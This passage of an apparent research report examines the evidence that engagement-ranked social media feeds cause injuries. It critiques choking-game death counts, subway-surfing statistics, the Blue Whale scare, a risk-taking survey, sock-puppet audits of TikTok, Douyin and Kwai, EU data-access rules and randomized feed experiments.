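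The advocacy groups' estimate appears in *Prevention of the Choking Game*, and the local television figure comes from KSTP's *‘Blackout Challenge’ resurfaces, experts warn it’s as dangerous as ever*. Taken at face value, the table would mean that choking games killed several times as many children in 2005 and 2006 (57) as the TikTok version did in two years. That comparison doesn't clear TikTok, because the later count includes only deaths that someone connected to the challenge. The figures are no better as evidence against TikTok, since none of them can show whether deaths rose after 2021. In early 2025, researchers writing for Texas A&M University (2025) were still relying on CDC's 2008 figures and calling for new ones.

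Death certificates might give a better measure if an analyst counted every accidental strangulation by age and year, whether or not it was attributed to the game. *A 25‐Year Nationwide Analysis of Mortality Trends due to Intentional Self‐Harm* used the CDC's database of death certificates from all 50 states to track suicides by hanging, strangulation and suffocation from 1999 to 2023. Applying the same method to accidents among 10- to 14-year-olds would give a series that doesn't depend on newspaper coverage. If the ranking of videos had greatly increased deaths, accidental strangulations should have risen in that age group after 2021, and risen less or not at all among adults in their forties.

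The test could rule out an epidemic, but it could easily miss a dozen real deaths. If accidental strangulation killed 40 children of the relevant ages in a normal year (again an invented number), twelve extra deaths over two years would raise the two-year total from 80 to 92. Chance alone would produce a total at least that high about one time in ten.

The other difficulty is that coroners may misclassify some of the game's victims as suicides. If they began to recognise the game and made this mistake less often, recorded accidental deaths would rise even if no more children had died. Analysts should therefore look at both categories together. It is uncertain how often the mistake happens. *Suicide or accident?* reviewed the circumstances of each death in a sample of children under 16. Of 31 suicides with many signs of risk, none appeared to be a mislabelled accident, though the parents had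 doubts in five cases. Eleven other suicides had fewer such signs, and one of those, a shooting, remained ambiguous. These findings give little support to the idea that many accidents are recorded as suicides, but the study was small and a few could have been.

The published cases also give a misleading picture of risk because they were selected by outcome. A 2015 systematic review, *Prevalence and associated harm of engagement in self-asphyxial behaviours (‘choking game’)*, collected 180 cases from medical reports, some dating back to the 1970s, and 99 of them were fatal. The death rate among all players must be far lower than this 55%, because children have played the game for generations. To estimate the real risk, researchers have to ask children in the general population whether they have played it, then compare the number of players with the number of deaths. The Oregon Public Health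 Division asked eighth-graders this question in 2008, in a survey that CDC published as *"Choking Game" Awareness and Participation Among 8th Graders*.

### Subway surfing in New York

Unlike choking games, subway surfing (riding on the roof or outside a train) happens in public, and the authorities record incidents. The practice is about as old as the subway. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the trains, recorded 490 reports of people riding outside them in 2019, 206 in 2021 and 928 in 2022. Police counted five deaths in 2023 and six in 2024.

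The size of the increase depends on the starting year. Reports in 2022 were 4.5 times those in 2021, when the pandemic was keeping many people off the trains, but only 1.9 times those in 2019. Some of the remaining increase may be due to publicity, because train crews and passengers who have read about subway surfing are more likely to report a teenager on a roof.

From 2023, New York City introduced several measures against subway surfing in quick succession. The MTA and the schools ran a publicity campaign, the police used drones to spot surfers, and social media companies removed videos at the authorities' request. If deaths had then fallen, the cause could have been any of these measures or a cold winter. Drones also detect surfers who would otherwise go unreported, so recorded incidents can rise while subway surfing declines.

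Deaths are harder to miss, but there are too few to compare one year with another. If the underlying rate stayed at six a year, chance would produce three or fewer in about 15% of years. A halving of deaths after a mass removal of videos would therefore be weak evidence that the removal worked. It would also be evidence about the first of the four questions, whether the injuries would have happened without the content, because the companies removed the videos without changing the ranking objective.

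Subway surfing illustrates how two of the routes to injury can combine. A rider may have got the idea from a video, as the family of 15-year-old Zackery Nazario alleges in a suit over his death in 2023, and may also be filming one of his own. The recommender would then have influenced him both by showing him the stunt and by offering him an audience. Death counts do not distinguish between these influences, and riders may also be motivated by older forms of bravado that involve neither.

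### The Blue Whale scare

Nobody has shown that an organised game called the Blue Whale challenge caused the wave of deaths described in the press. In the story, which spread from Russia in 2016, an online "curator" set a teenager a series of tasks that began harmlessly and ended in suicide. Newspapers in many countries soon attributed local deaths to the challenge, and some people online did present themselves as curators.

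*Examining the Self-Harm and Suicide Contagion Effects of the Blue Whale Challenge*, a study of YouTube videos and Twitter posts, found that people mostly posted to raise awareness and discourage participation, express sorrow, criticise those who took part, or describe an experience connected with the challenge. Counting posts about Blue Whale would therefore have measured concern about the challenge far more than participation in it.

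The warnings could still have caused harm. Most of the YouTube videos broke at least half of suicide-prevention specialists' guidelines for safe messaging, and only five were closed to minors. A recommender that promotes videos based on comments and shares does not distinguish a frightened parent passing on a warning from someone sharing a stunt, so it will promote a popular warning as much as a popular stunt. The warning could then reach a vulnerable teenager who had never heard of the game.

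The scare also affected scholarship. Seven of the ten studies from 2017 and 2018 in Kobilke and Markiewitz's list came from India, where Blue Whale dominated the news in 2017. They ask whether media attention has led researchers to study dangerous challenges rather than other challenges. It probably has, which matters for anyone who uses the number of publications to estimate harm.

### Asking people directly

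Surveys can avoid the main defect of case reports because they include people who were never hurt. *Social Media Use, Influencer Status, and Outdoor Risk-Taking in Australian Adults* (Cornell and Peden, 2025) surveyed 509 adult social media users in Australia in late October and early November 2023. It asked how long they spent on social media each day, whether they considered themselves influencers, and whether they had ever taken risks outdoors specifically to create content.

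Of the 58 people who called themselves influencers, 28 (48.3%) said they had taken such risks, compared with 20 (4.4%) of the other 451, a relative risk of about 11. Cornell and Peden report an odds ratio of 20, which compares the odds in the two groups (28 to 30 and 20 to 431) and exaggerates the difference when the outcome is common. The relative risk gives an attributable fraction of 53%, but reading this as the share of risk-taking that would disappear if nobody were an influencer assumes that being an influencer causes it.

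One of several reasons to doubt that figure is that the question is partly circular. Someone who never posts can't take a risk in order to post. A rock climber with no followers might take far greater risks than an influencer and still truthfully answer no. The survey therefore shows that people who make content are more likely to take risks for content, but not that they take more risks overall.

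Another is confounding by a third factor, such as age, that may affect both whether people are influencers and whether they take risks. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, 32.3% reported taking risks for content, compared with about 1% of people aged 55 or over, and influencers are probably younger than average. But age can explain at most part of the difference. Even if every influencer in the sample had been under 25, age alone would predict a rate of about 32%, well below the influencers' 48.3%.

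Personality might account for the rest. Cornell and Peden name thrill-seeking and impulsiveness as traits that could lead people both to social media and to cliff edges, but they didn't measure either. Each of their odds ratios comes from a simple comparison of two groups, with no adjustment even for age, although in their summary they attribute the ratios to "multivariate analyses", a term that usually means the researchers have adjusted for other factors.

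Careless answers could also inflate the result, because some members of paid online panels click yes to everything. If 20 of the 28 risk-taking influencers had done so, removing them would leave 8 risk-takers among 38 influencers, or 21%. The gap would still be large, but the odds ratio would fall from 20 to about 6. There is no evidence that this happened, but it is somewhat suspicious that one adult in nine in the sample claimed to be an influencer.

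The results for time spent online are weaker. People who had taken risks averaged 2.05 hours a day on social media, and the others averaged 1.37. But risk-taking didn't rise steadily with time spent. Of people who spent two to three hours a day, 20.9% had taken risks, compared with 16.4% of those who spent more than three. Creating content also takes time, so someone who films stunts will spend longer on social media for that reason alone.

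Influencers depend on being seen, so a ranking that favoured dramatic footage would give them a motive to take risks. The survey results are consistent with this explanation, but they could have been the same under any other ranking. Cornell and Peden did not ask respondents what their feeds rewarded or whether anyone had been injured. They call for regulation and for platforms to be accountable for promoting harmful content, which may be sensible, but their data are about the people who made the content, not how platforms promoted it.

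Other researchers have asked young people why they join in. The 2021 survey *Factors Contributing to Adolescents’ and Young Adults’ Participation in Web-Based Challenges* distinguishes harmful challenges, such as swallowing cinnamon, from those with minimal harm, such as the Ice Bucket Challenge, which raised money for research into the nerve disease ALS. This distinction is useful because the two kinds spread in much the same way. If people join both for similar reasons, such as wanting to do what their friends are doing, then the danger of the act, rather than the motive for joining, must account for much of the difference in injuries.

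People asked about their motives can say that a friend nominated them or that a stunt looked fun, but they usually can't say why a video appeared in their feed, and they can't know what would have appeared under a different scoring rule.

When the person has died, researchers interview relatives and friends, a method known as psychological autopsy. *Social media use of adolescents who died by suicide* reports that five of the adolescents had taken part in online challenges. Of these five, one girl had become ill from drinking too much water for a weight-loss challenge, and one boy had tried a choking challenge. Another girl had talked with a friend about Blue Whale and contacted a curator but, as far as the people interviewed knew, never completed any of its more dangerous tasks.

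The girl's case shows that Blue Whale, though largely a scare story, could still attract a teenager who was already in trouble. Her friend understood the challenge to be aimed at depressed people. If it was, depression may have led her to Blue Whale, and the order of events does not establish that the challenge led to her death. Relatives and friends may also search their memories harder for an explanation after a suicide, and they can only describe what they knew about.

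Measuring risk from five deaths requires asking the same questions about similar teenagers who are alive. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of the adolescents who died had taken part in a challenge. If 10% of living teenagers had also done so, there would be no association. If only 2% had, the odds ratio would be about 5.4, and researchers would then need to find out whether depression explained the association. The comparison would need platform records for both groups, because grieving parents and the parents of healthy children will not remember a teenager's feed equally well.

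## Audits of what recommenders show to vulnerable users

In an audit, researchers open an account posing as a distressed or reckless teenager, behave in a set way and record what the recommender shows them. This measures exposure directly, which is useful because parents can't reconstruct a teenager's feed from memory and hospital records don't describe it. Whether an audit also measures amplification depends on what the researchers compare the feed with.

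### Four ways to run an audit

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a paper about advertising to minors on TikTok, describes the usual steps of an audit. Researchers choose a question, write scenarios that specify a kind of user and a sequence of actions, have bots or people carry them out, and log what the platform recommends. An audit that uses artificial users is called a sock-puppet audit.

In the simplest audits, a script controls everything the accounts do, and the researchers vary one or two traits. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) compared accounts registered as under 18 with accounts registered as adults. If such accounts follow the same script and differ only in declared age, a consistent difference between their feeds must come from how TikTok treats age.

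A script can't linger on sad videos and skip cheerful ones because it can't distinguish them. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) solved this by using a language model to decide from a screenshot of each video whether to keep watching. They kept the account's starting point fixed and compared different rules for reacting to the videos that appeared.

Neither design shows what a real person would have watched without the recommender. A bot that clicks on whatever YouTube recommends may end up with extreme political videos, but that counts against the recommender only if a similar user who ignored the recommendations would have watched something milder. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built such a comparison from the browsing records of a panel of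 87,988 Americans.

They chose 125 viewing histories, mostly from heavy consumers of far-right videos, and assigned four bots to each. For the first 60 videos, all four bots watched exactly what the real person had watched, which gave YouTube no reason to treat them differently. Then one bot kept copying the person for another 60 videos, while the other three let YouTube choose. One took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random sidebar video, and one took a random video from the homepage. The difference measures the user's own pull:

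user's pull = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the recommender supplied

Under all three rules, bots following YouTube's recommendations drifted towards milder videos than the people had watched, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots switched from a far-right viewer's history to a moderate viewer's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar 30 to 40 videos after the switch, but a few were still on the homepage after 90.

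These findings concern politics on desktop computers in early 2023, and YouTube might treat self-harm videos differently. The real viewers had presumably found some of their videos through YouTube's recommendations, so the subtraction counts some of the recommender's influence as the user's. Separating the two would be even harder on TikTok, where the next video starts without a click. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) used a related design on TikTok, cloning accounts after a shared initial run and then trying different feed controls on the copies.

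The fourth method, data donation, uses real people's viewing records. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) invited 1,590 survey participants to request their TikTok records under European privacy law and share them. Of these, 430 signed up and 203 later dropped out, leaving at most 227 people, or one in seven of those invited. They supplied 4.2 million viewing records. Researchers using this method compare people who saw different things without holding anything fixed, so they face the same confounding as in any survey.

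Donated records also contain limited information. TikTok's viewing history gives only a link to each video and the time the user started watching. Researchers can work out how long a person watched, but not whether the video came from the For You feed, a search or a friend's message. The history of the boy whose best friend sent him the stunt would look the same if the recommender had shown it to him.

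### Thirty TikTok accounts over a week

Jamie and colleagues ran 30 new accounts from 1 to 7 January 2026. Half began by searching for phrases that express distress, such as feeling depressed and lonely, and half by searching for help with depression. Each account watched 14 search results on the first day and scrolled through 40 For You videos every day.

Each account watched every video for six to eight seconds. A third of the accounts then watched for another 25 seconds if the model classified the video as being about mental health, and skipped it if not. Another third did the opposite, and the rest always moved on without watching further. No account liked a video or followed anyone. The audit collected 8,727 videos, and the model later labelled the mental health ones as potentially supportive or potentially harmful.

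| How the account behaved | First search | Share about mental health | Share potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched mental health videos longer | Distress | 45.3% | 27.2% |
| Watched mental health videos longer | Help | 45.4% | 17.8% |
| Watched everything equally | Distress | 20.2% | 18.9% |
| Watched everything equally | Help | 16.3% | 13.0% |
| Skipped mental health videos | Distress | 12.6% | 11.7% |
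| Skipped mental health videos | Help | 10.9% | 8.8% |

The feeds were similar on the first day and diverged from the second day on. Accounts in the first and second pairs of rows differed only in how long they watched mental health videos, so a recommender that ignored viewing time would have shown them similar videos. The gap of 25 to 29 percentage points therefore measures amplification relative to such a recommender. It supports the route to self-harm in which looking at a post for a long time leads to being shown another like it. It doesn't show what the feed would have contained if TikTok had replaced viewing time with some other signal.

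The paper also reports that 42% of the For You videos shown to the accounts that watched longer were potentially harmful. This can't be reconciled with the table. For You videos were about 95% of what these accounts saw, so a rate of 42% would put the overall share at 40% or more, but the reported shares are 27% and 18%. The lower figures fit better with the paper's finding that accounts which searched for help and kept watching saw more supportive videos than harmful ones.

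Among the accounts that watched longer, those that had searched for help saw about a third fewer harmful videos than those that had not. The 14 search results could explain at most four of the nine percentage points between the two groups, so the search terms seem to have affected the For You feed as well. The size of that effect is uncertain because each group had only five accounts. Jamie and colleagues conclude that asking for help does not protect a user, which is right in the sense that harmful videos kept appearing.

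"Potentially harmful" is also a broad label. The largest categories were toxic positivity (cheerful messages that dismiss distress) and self-diagnosis. Videos about suicide and self-harm appeared somewhat less often, and the paper doesn't report how accurately the model identified them.

A human annotator checked the broader labels on 100 videos. The model, which was instructed to include doubtful cases, flagged every mental health video, but only 63% of the videos it flagged were about mental health. For harmful content, its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was 64.5%.

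The claim that avoiding mental health videos reduces exposure to them without eliminating it may rest largely on such errors. The model flagged a quarter of all videos, and if 37% of those flags were wrong, it flagged about 11% of the videos unrelated to mental health. An account that saw no mental health videos would then still have had about 11% of its videos flagged, almost exactly the share for the accounts that avoided the topic. The groups still differ after correcting for false alarms at that rate, with shares of roughly 39% for the accounts that watched mental health videos longer, 8% for those that watched everything equally and 1% for those that avoided the topic. These corrections are rough because they rest on a sample of 100 videos.

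Jamie and colleagues also infer that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed. But all 30 accounts made a search, so there is no way to tell how much mental health content TikTok would have shown them without one.

### Harmful videos on Douyin and Kwai

*When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) audited two Chinese video services, Douyin (the Chinese counterpart of TikTok) and Kwai. The researchers first surveyed 683 adolescents aged 12 to 17 about their habits, then set up accounts to match. Some accounts were new, and others had liked 10 to 20 ordinary videos and followed 30 to 50 accounts. In July, October and December 2025, the researchers collected 168,165 videos recommended to these accounts. A model trained on hand-labelled examples classified 10,268 of the videos (6.11%) as potentially harmful to teenagers.

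Sexualised images of minors made up 53.2% of the flagged videos, a grave harm but distinct from the physical injuries this report covers. Life-threatening risk-taking made up 16.8%, and deliberate self-injury or extreme body modification made up 3.8%. The last two categories together account for 2,110 videos, or about one in 80 recommendations.

In testing, 96.41% of the classifier's flags were correct, but half of the test videos were harmful. Nearly all videos in a real feed are harmless, so there are far more chances for false alarms. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.43% of the harmless test videos. If it did the same in the feeds, only about 3% of the videos were actually harmful and more than half of the flags were wrong.

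That is probably too pessimistic. Zhou and colleagues also collected 8,551 videos in Youth Mode, a restricted setting for minors, and report no harmful ones. At a false-alarm rate of 3.43%, the model would have wrongly flagged nearly 300 of them. The model seems to make few mistakes on bland material, and the true share of harmful videos in ordinary feeds could be anywhere from about 3% to 7%.

In September 2025 the Chinese government began a campaign against content harmful to minors. Zhou and colleagues tracked two accounts, both with a declared age of 15, from before the campaign until after it.

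| Account | July 2025 | October 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, with no history | 14.64% of 4,747 videos | 2.90% of 5,608 | 3.13% of 1,404 |
| With some likes and follows | 12.92% of 4,080 videos | 3.14% of 5,063 | 3.90% of 1,308 |

The harmful share fell by 80% for one account and 76% for the other. Both falls are far too large to be due to chance, and the classifier's errors are more likely to have hidden part of the decline than created it. It is harder to attribute the decline to the crackdown, because the audit has no control group, such as a service or type of video outside the crackdown. July is a school holiday in China and October mostly isn't, so teenagers may have been posting different things. The companies may also have changed their recommenders for unrelated reasons.

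Even if the crackdown caused the whole decline, it may have done so by removing videos rather than by changing how the companies ranked them. Only 38% of the harmful videos found on Kwai in June were still available the following January, while 96% of those found in October were still available three months later. That pattern would fit a one-off purge, which does not test the ranking objective, just as the removal of subway-surfing videos in New York did not.

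On 6 December, one account with a declared age of 17 opened the comments on more than 50 harmful videos, without liking or posting anything. Harmful videos made up 32.16% of its recommendations that day and 50.68% the next, an increase of 18.5 percentage points, or 58% in relative terms. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a 50% spike, but 50% is roughly the level the share reached. The share stayed above 41% until 10 December, then fell to 12–13%.

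The account's harmful share had been 4.01% in October, so it had clearly changed, but this is one account on one occasion. Reading the comments usually keeps the video open longer, so the extra viewing time could have caused the change. A cloned account that watched the same videos without opening the comments would have separated the effect of reading comments from that of viewing time.

Zhou and colleagues also analysed 51,287 comments on harmful videos. In the category of self-injury and extreme body modification, 3.5% of comments expressed a wish to do the same. Their example is a commenter who wanted several facial piercings, which many people would not call self-harm. The comments also don't show whether anyone went through with it, and people who comment are a small, unusual share of viewers. The 3.5% is evidence that some viewers consider imitation, but it can't be used as a rate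 of injury.

A third of all the comments tagged another user, often with no other text. Some of these tags would have brought friends to the video with little influence from their own recommendations. An audit that uses artificial accounts without friends can't detect that kind of spread.

### Who decides what is harmful

Studies differ in how they label videos at least as much as in the feeds they record. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (Xue, Nishimine and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,492 short videos that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube had recommended to 396 artificial profiles in April and May 2023. The profiles represented 8-year-olds, 16-year-olds and 16-year-olds struggling with their mental health, and varied by sex and race. Thirty-two coders judged whether videos were aimed at children, problematic for children under 13, or mentally distressing.

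Xue and colleagues counted a label if even one coder had applied it. Under this rule, 833 of the 1,676 videos with usable captions (50%) counted as distressing. Yet the average distress score across all the videos was only 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most coders usually saw nothing distressing. The rule inflates the count. For example, if five people each wrongly flag one harmless video in ten, 41% of harmless videos will have at least one flag.

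The distressing videos included frightening animals, film clips, make-up influencers and tours of luxurious homes. Some of these might upset a child, but few are likely to lead to physical injury. Xue and colleagues pooled the profiles, so their analysis doesn't show whether the struggling 16-year-olds received worse recommendations than the others.

Audits differ on whether younger users see more harmful content, perhaps partly because they label content differently. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025) found that accounts with a declared age of 13 generally saw more harmful content than accounts with a declared age of 18. On YouTube, 5.17% of the videos shown to passively scrolling 13-year-old accounts were low-severity mental health content. On Instagram, however, 18-year-old accounts saw slightly more videos with sensitive themes (4.67% against 3.5%). *Towards an Automated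 Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, as summarised by Jamie and colleagues, found nearly identical rates for minors and adults, and Zhou and colleagues found no consistent pattern among ages 13, 15 and 17. At most, these results show that declaring a young age does not reliably protect a user in an ordinary feed.

In Zhou and colleagues' sample, harmful videos received half as many likes as harmless ones on Douyin and 89% as many on Kwai. Xue and colleagues likewise found that distressing videos had fewer views and likes. These findings complicate the case against ranking for engagement, because a recommender that promoted whatever most people liked would tend to rank such videos lower. However, neither study measured viewing time, and the TikTok audit suggests that personalised ranking can still show many of these videos to the minority who linger on them.

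### 255 million views

People often cite view counts as evidence of amplification. *A content analysis of the Orbeez® Gel Blaster injury challenge on TikTok* examined 125 videos about a 2022 craze for shooting water-filled beads from toy guns, sometimes at strangers. A researcher found the videos between 5 and 11 October 2022 by searching five hashtags and taking 25 videos from each. The videos had 255.5 million views in total.

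Most of those views went to a few videos. The median video had 392,700 views, and one with 51.4 million accounted for a fifth of the total. Only 15 of the 125 videos showed any safety precaution, nearly always eye protection, and five mentioned an injury. The beads can damage eyes. The paper describes a teenager who temporarily lost his sight in one eye and cites two studies that together report 36 serious cases.

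None of this measures how many views the ranking added. A view can come from the For You feed, a search, a followed account or a link from a friend. Businesses selling the toys posted 34 of the videos, so some viewers may have come through marketing. If the videos would have had 200 million views under another ranking rule, the ranking added about a fifth of the total, but if they would have had 300 million, it reduced their views.

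### The French scar decision

In March 2024 the Italian Competition Authority fined three TikTok companies a total of €10 million over dangerous content such as videos of the "French scar" challenge, in which young people marked their own faces. The regulator said in its announcement, *TikTok sanctioned for an unfair commercial practice* (2024), that TikTok had failed to monitor such content adequately or to apply its own guidelines with teenagers' vulnerability in mind. It also found that the content was "systematically re-proposed to users as a result of their algorithmic profiling", and that the system's aim was to increase interactions and time spent, and thereby advertising revenue.

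TikTok disagreed with the antitrust decision, saying that French scar content had averaged just 100 searches a day in Italy before the authority announced its investigation, according to ANSA's *TikTok 'disagrees' with Antitrust decision* (2024). Search counts are a weak answer to a complaint about recommendations, because a For You feed shows people videos they never searched for.

The decision is still limited as evidence about injury. The authority was enforcing consumer law, so it had to decide whether TikTok had treated its users unfairly. Its announcement gives no count of people hurt and no estimate of how often users would have seen the videos under a different ranking. It directly links the engagement objective to repeated exposure as a finding about how the system works and its purpose, but does not quantify that link.

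### Bots, people and results that expire

Artificial accounts behave differently from real users. The TikTok bots spent the same 25 extra seconds on every mental health video, every day, which is more consistent than a teenager would be. They had no friends on the app and watched only 40 videos a day, while the median user watches about 90, according to a study cited in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*. Platforms can also detect such accounts, and one of the 30 was suspended during the week.

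Researchers have some good replies to the objection that audit bots are artificial. Bots that copy real viewing histories, as on YouTube, at least inherit a real person's habits. The artificiality is also partly deliberate. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter, notes that automated audits can reveal what an algorithm does by default, which users' own activity would otherwise obscure. And it would be unethical to expose a distressed 14-year-old to a feed of self-harm videos as an experiment. These replies are more convincing for claims about the recommender, such as that it responds strongly to viewing time, than for claims about how many harmful videos a typical teenager sees.

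Findings also go out of date. *The DSA's Blind Spot* lists low reproducibility and short-lived results among the main weaknesses of current audits, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues say that nobody can now recreate YouTube as it was before its 2019 changes. Repeating audits regularly helps. The audit of Douyin and Kwai provided information about the crackdown only because the same accounts had been running in July. An investigator looking into one injury can use an old result if someone happened to run the audit around the time of the injury, but that is mostly luck.

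The lack of a comparison feed is a more serious limitation. Most audits compare different users under the same ranking, but isolating the effect of optimizing for engagement requires comparing the same user under different rankings. Auditors can partly do this with cloned accounts if the platform offers a choice of feeds. Outsiders can't change how TikTok scores videos, however, and the cleanest evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign real users to different feeds. Only those experiments can track effects beyond the screen, because bots can't be physically injured.

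### What Article 40 gives researchers

Several older data sources have closed. Boutopoulou (2026) reports in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023 and Meta shut CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, in 2024. YouTube has also removed functions that many earlier audits relied on.

Researchers can now also get data under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which imposes special duties on services that at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use each month. These include TikTok and the main services of Meta, Google and X, and Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission added Reddit and Roblox in August 2026. Article 40 requires these companies to share data with researchers in two ways.

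Paragraph 12 covers public data, which researchers request directly from the company. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, reports that applicants in the first year faced inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor-quality data.

Paragraph 4 also covers private data, including personalised recommendation histories and internal documents. National regulators, rather than the companies, decide which researchers qualify. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles much of this work because most of the largest platforms have their EU headquarters there. According to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, researchers must first consider whether public data would be enough.

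This second kind of access is recent. The European Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, and national authorities were only starting to assess the first applications on 29 October, according to a statement published by Medienrat (2025), a Belgian media regulator. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reported that legal, technical and organisational barriers were still hindering research. At a conference in September 2026, the researcher Katrin Weller discussed how Article 40 was working, and Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, described the access it provides as "helpful, but not a perfect solution".

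Recommendation histories would be much better than donated data for research on injuries. They could include people who would never volunteer, and might show which videos the recommender had chosen. Internal documents could be even more useful if they contain the results of a company's own tests of different rankings, because outside audits lack that comparison.

Article 40 still gives access only for research on systemic risks in the EU, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). This makes it a poor tool for finding out what one child saw, and bereaved families have sought those records by other means. Recommendation histories also don't show whether users were injured, so researchers would have to link them to the same people's medical records, which platforms don't hold.

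## Experiments that change the feed or remove it

A randomized experiment avoids the bias caused by recommenders showing more stunts to thrill-seekers. Researchers randomly assign users to keep the usual ranking or get an alternative, so each group starts with about the same proportion of thrill-seekers, depressed teenagers and careless drivers. If one group then has more injuries than the other, and the gap is larger than chance would explain, the difference in ranking caused the extra injuries.

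The experiments below measured political feelings, mood and time online, mostly in adults. None measured injury, but they still show how much a change of ranking affects people and what obstacles a trial measuring injury would face.

### Reordering real users' feeds

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. The 9,386 adult participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the 30 to 50 posts Facebook, Reddit or X was about to show and showed a changed list instead. A control group saw the platform's own order. Two of the alternatives only reordered posts. One moved up posts that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and the other also moved down insults and outrage. The remaining three replaced political posts or added news.

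The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by an average of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale across all five. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being or on support for partisan violence, the closest they came to measuring physical harm.

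The extra 19 seconds a day on X suggest that its ranking wasn't maximizing the time people spent there, so a company might be able to choose a less harmful ranking without losing users. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones. It also only reordered posts that an engagement ranker had already picked from a much larger pool. If the ranker had picked a post showing a stunt, that post would usually still be somewhere on the list, so reordering is a milder change than replacing the ranker's objective.

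*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of seeing fewer or more political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. A language model flagged the posts. For a week, some of the 1,256 participants had these posts pushed far down their X feeds, which cut their exposure by 91%, while others had extra ones inserted. Feelings towards the opposing party warmed by 2.1 points out of 100 in the first group and cooled by 2.5 in the second. People who saw fewer hostile posts also rated themselves about five points less angry and four points less sad while scrolling, but a survey after the experiment found no lasting difference in mood.

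The same method would work for dangerous stunts if researchers removed them from feeds, but nobody could ethically show teenagers more stunts to count the injuries. It would measure how the stunts affect people, not whether ranking for engagement promotes them. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, although The Decoder, an AI news site, has since reported that people with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts.

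*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined what an engagement objective selects by comparing two lists of posts for each of 806 Twitter users. One list was the top ten posts in the user's ranked feed, and the other was the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the posts in random order. They judged that the ranked posts expressed more anger than the newest ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to political opponents (by 0.24).

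Milli and colleagues also assembled a third list from the posts that users said they wanted to see, and it contained less anger and hostility than the engagement ranking. This is a rare comparison between two objectives, engagement and stated preference, so it addresses the fourth question directly. However, the researchers built the list afterwards from posts they had already collected, and users rated the posts in a survey instead of using a changed feed.

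### Chronological and random feeds

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 4,965 American users were paid to use either the For You feed or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Some participants had been using the For You feed beforehand and others the chronological one, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

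Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to For You became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations, and more conservative in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12. Among the 3,759 who had already been using For You, switching to the chronological feed had no detectable effect on political views, even though this group was three times as large. Neither switch affected well-being.

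Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry partly by whom people follow. The For You feed led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following these activists after switching it off. A long-time user's chronological feed is therefore partly a product of the algorithm. If the For You feed shows a boy several stunt accounts and he follows them, a chronological feed will keep showing him stunts. Researchers who turned off the ranking would find that he saw nearly as many stunts as before, and could wrongly conclude that the ranking had never mattered.

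*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) avoided this problem by replacing the ranking with random posts. The experiment ran on a TikTok-like Indian platform that Kalra calls TipTop, with 2 million users in the random group and 6 million controls. Kalra measured exposure to toxic posts, meaning political posts that attack or threaten India's Muslim minority, so the study is relevant to mob violence.

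Over a month, people with random feeds viewed 27% fewer toxic posts and spent 35% less time on the app. They also viewed 14% fewer posts overall, so roughly half of the fall in toxic views came from using the app less, and the rest came from toxic posts making up a smaller share of what they saw. They shared 20% fewer toxic posts, a smaller fall than in views, because they became more likely to share the toxic posts they saw.

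The experiment also changed how toxic posts were distributed among users, which the average doesn't show. Users who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment saw 49% fewer than similar controls, who viewed 38 in the month. Those who had seen the fewest went from about 10 to 13. A random feed would probably also show fewer stunts to thrill-seekers and a few more to cautious children. Injuries would fall if thrill-seekers are much more likely to copy what they see. But Kalra also found that the users most affected by the change spent more time on other apps, which might show them the same things.

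### Alternatives that could make things worse

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 desktop users for six weeks and hid rude or hostile posts and comments from some of them. Those users' symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect.

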